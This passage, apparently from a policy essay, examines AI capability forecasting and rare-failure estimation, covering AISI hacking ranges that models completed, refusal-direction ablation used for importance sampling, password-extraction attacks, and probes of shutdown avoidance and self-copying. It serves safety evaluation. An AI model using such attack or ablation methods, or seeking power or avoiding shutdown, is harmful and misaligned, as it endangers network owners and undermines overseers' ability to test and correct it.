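Fitting a trend line to only the latest models makes its forecasts much less precise. Suppose models typically land half a doubling above or below the line, a factor of about 1.4. With six models spread evenly over one year, the 90% range for a model released a year later would extend a factor of about 4.7 above and below the forecast. With 14 models spread over six years, the factor would be about 2.1. Both ranges assume that the trend continues, which is a bigger assumption for the long series because AI companies trained their models very differently in 2019.

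### The bend in 2024

METR's original paper noted a possible speed-up in progress in 2024, based on only about six models. A forecaster can represent a speed-up by letting the trend line bend, which adds two adjustable numbers: the date of the bend and the slope after it. The bent line can't fit the past worse than the straight one, since a straight line is a bent line with equal slopes on both sides. A closer fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that the bent line will predict better.

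A test on later models is much more informative. The forecaster fits both lines to models released before some date, freezes them, and sees which comes closer to the models released afterwards. If both lines put the horizon at one hour on that date, then a year later the straight line from the table predicts 3.4 hours and a line bent to the 89-day rate predicts 17. Results above 7.6 hours, the halfway point measured in doublings, favour the bend, and lower results favour the straight line. The forecaster needs several later models, in case one is an outlier, and has to choose the date of the bend without looking at them.

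*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a calculation that amounts to a small test of this kind. Using METR's results for leading models since late 2024, AISI found that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it, so Mythos Preview was fairly close to the trend line implied by the earlier models. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, which is twice the rate of the long trend but less than half the rate since 2024 in the table.

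This evidence favours a bend in the trend, though a milder one than the 89-day figure suggests. However, it comes from a single model, and AISI used the 80% horizon while the table uses the 50% one. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, are disputed, so they can't settle whether the trend has bent.

### Two hacking results above the trend

AISI fits a similar trend to hacking ability alone. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

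The February estimate had looked robust because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each earlier model in turn. This means no single past model was responsible for the trend, but a regulator needs to know whether the next model will follow it, and the check can't show that.

AISI also cannot say how far above the trend line the two models were, because it ran out of hard tasks. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. A forecaster who recorded "12 hours" for these models would unintentionally truncate the tail. Even below 12 hours, the task lengths are rough, since AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks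 and relied on estimates for the rest.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Later models can help show which. If a single advance made both models, say, four times better than the old trend line predicted, later models should also be about four times better than it predicts. If growth itself has sped up, the gap should keep widening.

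### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack described earlier. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. A later saved version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 runs is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed it before. AISI concludes that notable jumps don't always require a new model release. A rule that requires one round of tests per named model could therefore miss a jump between checkpoints of the same model.

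AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

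| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than AISI had planned. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network also had no human security team to notice an intruder. AISI's prediction presumably assumed the intended setup, so it is less clear that the prediction failed. But the setup error doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors never did.

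AISI said that progress in hacking during 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it kept revising its forecasts upward, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro. Repeated errors in the same direction are a sign that the forecaster is giving too much weight to older models.

Pass rates can also miss progress. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much.

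### Sudden abilities

A change from no successes to all successes in one generation looks like a sudden new ability. Researchers argued about such changes before any model could attack a network. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of their examples, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply.

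Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right still scores zero. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

A task with many steps has the same effect. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt, it completes n steps with probability p^n.

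| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 36% | 19% |
| 98% | 67% | 52% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% increases the chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 67%. On The Last Ones, the increase from 3 to 6 successes in 10 would require the success rate per step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

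Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly. If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would average about 18 steps, and one that finished 6 times in 10 would average about 25. AISI credits GPT-5.5 with 3 successes (one more than Anterola and colleagues list), but it and the newer Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps. So some steps must be much harder than others, and a model that learns to get past one of those can improve its success rate very quickly.

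Schaeffer's argument implies that forecasters may be able to predict an ability before it appears by measuring partial progress. But steady improvement in a model can still abruptly change what an attacker can do with it. Although an all-or-nothing score may exaggerate the change in a model's arithmetic, it can describe an attack quite accurately, because a hacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may not get the data.

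How abrupt the change is depends on whether the attacker can try again. With a 90% success rate per step and ten independent attempts, an attacker has a 73% chance of completing a 20-step attack at least once, slightly better than the 67% chance from a single attempt at 98% per step. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed therefore becomes dangerous earlier, with a weaker model, than one whom defenders lock out after the first failure.

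A regulator could track success on individual steps and set its threshold to trigger well before complete attacks become likely. This works best when testers know the steps. On Zero Energy, the testers had not planted a route, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, so there was no agreed list of steps to count.

### Steady growth in the Epoch index

Broader measures show fewer jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites a similar figure, 16.6 points a year, as Epoch AI's trend for leading models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the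 models that exceeded AISI's hacking trends, were released between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is evidence against the idea that AI progress in general has become erratic. A regulator could reasonably estimate the average capability of next year's best models by adding 16 points.

However, an index can miss a jump in one area. Suppose it were a plain average in which hacking had a tenth of the weight. If hacking ability advanced two years' worth in one year while everything else stayed on trend, the index would rise about 18 points instead of 16.6. That difference would be hard to notice because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 96 with an interval from about 86 to 103, which is wider than a year of growth. Intervals for recent, heavily tested models may be narrower, but a gap of a point or two would still be easy to dismiss as noise.

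Danger can grow unevenly even when a model's score rises steadily. If the model's chance of completing a task follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises, each extra point adds little to that chance while the task is far too hard, then adds much more over a short range of scores. AISI's results are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's. The index is better for measuring the overall pace of progress, while the hacking tests better show whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold.

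### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is more basic than test scores. He also proposes that they agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

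A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI applies the measure to base models, which have finished the main stage of training on text (pretraining) but not the later stages that teach them to follow instructions or reason at length. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed sample of company code that OpenAI kept out of training.

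The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw at different scores. For the middle column, we assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
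| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit wouldn't become outdated when researchers found more efficient ways to pretrain models, because those improvements also lower perplexity. Developers already monitor prediction error during training, so they could see a model approaching the limit and stop. Some older evidence suggests that perplexity is a better guide than size to what a model has learned. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, studied models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and found similar patterns of learning at the same perplexity, whatever the model's size.

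The main weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its finished models got far better over that time, mostly because of reasoning and other later training. GPT-5 also outperforms GPT-4.5 despite very likely using less training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to better techniques after pretraining.

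OpenAI's scores are also an example of where a trend line would have failed. A line fitted to its base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have been nearly flat, predicting little change for 2026. According to Mowshowitz, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was a huge leap beyond GPT-5.2.

Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and calculated their base models' perplexity on text and code published after their training data ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch index score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have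 continued under a limit, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

On those figures, models held at the limit would take about 23 months to gain what they now gain in 12. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, or to a world with a limit in place. The second caveat matters more, because his formula is a trend fitted to 19 past models whose developers were free to improve both base models and later training. If developers couldn't improve their base models, they would probably put much more money and effort into later training, and that part of progress could speed up.

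Critics also object that scores aren't directly comparable between companies, a view that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and both affect the score. Ivanov's study suggests that these difficulties are manageable. He adjusted for tokens, tested models from several developers on the same data, and found that perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' index scores. He could do this because the models were open. For closed models, an independent evaluator would need access to each company's base model, which companies don't normally release.

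Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. As with the classified cyber benchmark, a developer may want its model to score badly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite if the test text contained a Z, but the model could be as capable as any other. An evaluator would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

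Perplexity also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.3, a fall in log-perplexity from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove half. If Pachocki is right, a regulator who assumed that each fall of 0.1 had about the same effect would underestimate the gains of the most capable models.

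OpenAI linked particular scores to particular abilities after the fact, using only its own models. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, they would have little evidence that a model at 0.69 was dangerous or that one at 0.71 was safe. The limit would still give them a reason to stop and test more widely before going beyond the range they knew, as long as they also tested models above it that had improved through later training.

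## Estimating rare behaviour from a limited number of tests

Users will run a model far more often than its developers can test it. A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while leading models answer billions a day, so the tests can easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests.

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under that limit would still cause about 1,000 failures in a million uses. For n trials with no failures, the limit is about 3/n.

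| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But testers would probably also see no failures from a model that fails fairly often in use. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, they would see no failures in 3,000 trials 74% of the time, yet the model would fail about 100 times in every million uses.

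The trials also have to be independent, and in many tests they aren't. A developer who runs each of 100 questions 30 times has 3,000 results but has tested only 100 questions. If 1% of the questions people ask reliably cause a failure, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them, however many times the developer repeats each one.

### A probability for each query

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, recovers some of that information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question the query's elicitation probability. In this example it is 0.1%, even if a tester saw only a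 refusal.

Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Q(100) is roughly the highest elicitation probability a tester would expect among 100 queries, and Q(1,000,000) is roughly the highest among a million. If testers can extrapolate Q(n) from small n to large n, they can forecast three things about a model in wide use.

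One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which indicates how well the best of n attacks will work. Another is how often queries exceed some fixed probability, such as 50%. The last is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour if the model answers each one once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

### Extending the tail

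To extend Q(n), Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of only three families of curves, much as averages tend to follow the normal curve. The team assumes one of these, the Gumbel family, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The conversion maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.6, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6.

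If the Gumbel assumption holds, the share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for the score gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the opposite sign for b, apparently by mistake.) Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, in which C and β are constants that depend on a and b:

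−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents a 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest a 1-in-100 query. The fitted scores span a tenfold range of rarity, and a forecast for a million queries extends the line a further thousandfold.

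The reason given for expecting a Gumbel curve is an analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers put more optimisation into training, and searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation. This makes the assumption plausible, but whether it works has to be checked against data.

### A toy forecast

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of that probability falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one third for a tenfold increase in queries (another base would give the same forecast). If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will reach 4 × (2/3)³, or about 1.19, at a million queries. This corresponds to a probability of 10^(−1.19), or about 6.5%. A tester who has seen nothing worse than 1 in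 10,000 would therefore forecast that the worst of a million queries will elicit the behaviour about once in 15 tries.

The table shows what happens if only the result for 1,000 queries changes.

| Highest among 1,000 queries | Forecast for 10,000 | Forecast for 100,000 | Forecast for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 18% | 42% |

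Changing one data point by a factor of ten in either direction moves the forecast for a million queries from 6.5% to 0.13% or 42%. Lowering the result for 100 queries from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million would also change the forecast, raising it to 18%, because the line through the two points would be steeper. A real forecast uses ten points, which makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is still sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

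The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the scores' tail, which two results can't determine. Fitting the tail of a normal curve to the same two points would give a forecast of 2.2% for a million queries instead of 6.5%.

Low probabilities can also add up. On the original curve, no single query is expected to produce a harmful answer more than about 6.5% of the time. But if the model answered each of the million queries once, it would give about 1.3 harmful answers on average, with a roughly 70% chance of at least one.

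### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because calculating that takes only a single pass through the model. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

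To study misaligned actions, researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might give its assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and measured the probability that it would choose the misaligned option.

Most forecasts of worst-query risk used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk across 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The comparison method, log-normal, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

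| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method was better in every row, which supports fitting the tail separately. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly describes ordinary queries, and it underestimated the worst-query risk of misuse 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The small errors for worst-case misaligned actions are less impressive because some of the probabilities were already high during the test. In cases where none had been above 50%, the Gumbel error rose to 0.19.

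The Gumbel method's own large errors are more worrying. For misuse, 72% of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 1,000. The paper's better-known result, that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

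Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key word. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, over 10,000 queries in total.

The forecasts covered increases of at most about a thousandfold, but real use can be a million times larger than a test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That is reasonable only if the rarest queries are more extreme versions of those in the test, rather than a different kind of query.

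### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Calculating the probability that a model produces one particular sentence takes little compute, but a model can word a harmful answer in countless ways. Estimating the combined probability of these wordings by repeated sampling takes a huge number of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling, an established method for studying rare events.

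The idea is to sample from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much more often it does so. Testers collect k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

For each answer xᵢ, P is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, and U is the probability that the unsafe version would. The last term, h, is 1 if a judge (here another language model) finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

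Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a query 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives one 20% of the time. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, testers would find about 100 harmful answers, and their estimate of the original model's rate would be 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Testers who took 500 samples from the original model would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

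In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The unsafe version therefore has to misbehave often while otherwise writing like the original. To make theirs, Angell and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing, then partly removed it. They also tried blending the two versions' predictions and using the unsafe version to write only the start of an answer. They then chose the combination that seemed likely to give the steadiest estimates.

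Before testing the method, the researchers gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The middle column below shows how often a single answer was harmful when the model always picked the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
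| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models look equally safe on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries, so a short test can miss both the risk and the differences between models. Importance sampling gave about the same probabilities as these large samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

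The judge could distort both sets of results. If a model gave 10,000 safe answers to a request, even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 safe answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need a judge with a far lower false-alarm rate. Angell and colleagues list fallible judges as a limitation, and add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that a judge misses.

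The evidence for the method's accuracy also does not cover the rarest events. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answers, since they had nothing to compare the estimate with. For some requests the method gives probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not reveal the error.

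Small changes in a query can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million, but its most harmful rewording had a risk of 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same question.

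The team dealt with this by using some of the rewordings to predict the worst results among the rest, which worked well. This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the group being predicted was only about 2.3 times as large as the group used to predict it. The team also appears to have split the data by rewording, in which case nearly every request was in both groups in some form.

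### Estimates of zero and closed models

Importance sampling can also search for rare *queries* instead of rare answers, but it can then fail in a more misleading way. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. For the rarest events, the search often found no triggering query and so returned an estimate of exactly zero, which a regulator might easily mistake for proof of safety.

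Methods that search the model's internal activity instead of its inputs avoid most of these zero estimates, but they have other biases. Parulekar and Liu compared two such methods using a scoring rule in which the user sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own method usually scored better when the two errors counted about equally. The other method tended to overestimate, and could score better when underestimates counted much more. A regulator who considers underestimating a risk far worse than overestimating it may therefore prefer the second method, even though it is less accurate.

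The methods described so far mostly need a model's weights, or at least its exact output probabilities, which outside testers often don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only prompts and answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, makes small changes to them to find prompts that produce even more extreme behaviour, and repeats. The estimated probability of behaviour beyond a chosen limit is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last group that crosses the limit. If three stages each keep 10% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts in the last group cross the limit, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

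Eshra and colleagues could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 queries. They tested ten open-weight models for excessively long answers and for repetitive ones, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for long answers. Their prompts are strings of randomly chosen tokens, not requests from real users. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

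### Training a model to fail predictably

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) retests the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real ChatGPT prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. The behaviour being forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, although in the original experiments it had more often overestimated it.

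They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance. The highest-scoring query in a test of 1,000 is treated as a 1-in-1,000 query, but it could easily be 1-in-330 or 1-in-20,000. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make forecasts too high. The second is that the tail may curve away from the line in either direction. The third, and most dangerous, is that the test set may not contain some rare kind of query. The line then describes only the ordinary kinds, and the forecast is too low.

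Schwarzer and Niekum's main experiment reproduces that last problem. A model's system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the other prompts are attempts to extract it. About 0.3% of those prompts are attacks that a search algorithm optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts nearly always contains at least one.

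No method can forecast a model's responses to unusual queries from its responses to common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to be easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test group and a large deployment group, use the test group to forecast the worst results in the deployment group, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

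A model can satisfy this goal by becoming more dangerous until it matches a pessimistic forecast. In one trial without such safeguards, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a query's risk. A gentler version is designed to keep the model as close as possible to its original behaviour.

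| Experiment | Reduction in squared forecast error |
|---|---|
| Password game, main version | About 60 times |
| Navigation game with rare traps, main version | 14 times |
| Harder password game, gentle version | 4.4 times |
| Real toxic prompts, gentle version | 3.2 times |

These are reductions in squared error, which look larger than reductions in the error itself. A 60-fold reduction makes the errors, measured in powers of ten, about 8 times smaller, and a 3.2-fold reduction makes them about 1.8 times smaller. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6 in the password game, but by a factor of 15 in the navigation game, where the new method reduced it slightly less.

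The main version succeeded largely by making the model safer. It lowered the highest chance of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, which would leave a developer with little need for a forecast. It also narrowed the spread of scores, which by itself reduces forecast errors. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for that in the harder password game, the main version's forecasts were worse than before training, while the gentle version's were still about 3.5 times better in squared error. They describe the adjustment as one of several possible diagnostics, but it suggests that the gentle version's modest gains are the better evidence that training can make a model's failures more predictable.

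Training a model against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score is based only on the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password a little later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, the model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. After training, it never did. A regulator who relied on such forecasts would want the same kind of check, with a measure that the developer hadn't used in training.

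The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of their tasks were artificial, so the approach has not been tested on anything like a frontier model. It has one safety advantage over importance sampling, which deliberately produces many failures. Those failures are tolerable when the model only produces a rude word, but much less so when it is an agent with internet access, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when it tested models with their cyber-safety filters off.

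Schwarzer and Niekum also advise against relying on methods that overestimate, because the size of the overestimate depends on the tail's shape and on how the forecaster fits the line, so it isn't a dependable safety margin. A developer can instead make the forecast as accurate as possible and then add a margin of known size. This seems right when a good forecast is available. When every available method is crude, Parulekar and Liu's view that the choice depends on the use is more persuasive. A cautious auditor of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, while a user who can't tolerate many false alarms may prefer a less biased one.

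### New queries and new models

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. That may be roughly true of everyday use, especially if the developer builds the test from recent conversations. It is less likely to be true of attackers, who adapt to the model and share what works. If someone publishes a successful jailbreak, a query that was one in a billion could become one in a thousand within days, even though the model hasn't changed.

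Schwarzer and Niekum measured a mild version of this problem. When they tested the untrained model with only the weakest family of attacks and deployed it against the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, so it is not enough to check that the test queries resemble real ones on average.

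The forecasts also describe only the model that testers ran. More runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the simulated network it never broke into, would have allowed a more precise estimate of its success rate, but wouldn't have revealed that its successor would succeed every time. Further training can change every elicitation probability, so a developer needs a new forecast for each version it releases, and arguably for each version it uses internally.

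Within those limits, a developer can check these forecasts almost immediately, unlike predictions about next year's models. Before release, a company could state how many harmful answers of a given kind it expects in the first 100 million answers, then count them after release. Jones and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the developer updates the forecast as real queries arrive.

Counting unsafe answers would take a lot of work, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms in 100 million answers, and someone would have to review them. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't count unsafe answers at all, because it never sees the queries.

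## Test conditions that understate what a model can do

A test can miss even a common ability if the testers gave the model poor tools, too little money or only one try. A company applies a capability threshold by comparing it with a measured score, which depends on the model but also on the tools it could use, the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and the marking rules. Changing any of these test conditions can move the same model across the threshold. Weak elicitation is therefore dangerous when a company wants to rule out a capability.

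### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a task each time it tries. A tester who runs it once will almost certainly record a failure. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Repeated attempts help an attacker who can tell which one worked. Someone trying to break into a server knows immediately. Someone with 100 plans for making a pathogen, only one of them sound, would have to test them in a laboratory, and with time to test only one would still have a 1% chance of success. For abilities whose results are easy to check, a regulator should therefore look at the success rate over as many attempts as an attacker could make. For other abilities, the success rate on a single attempt is closer to the real danger.

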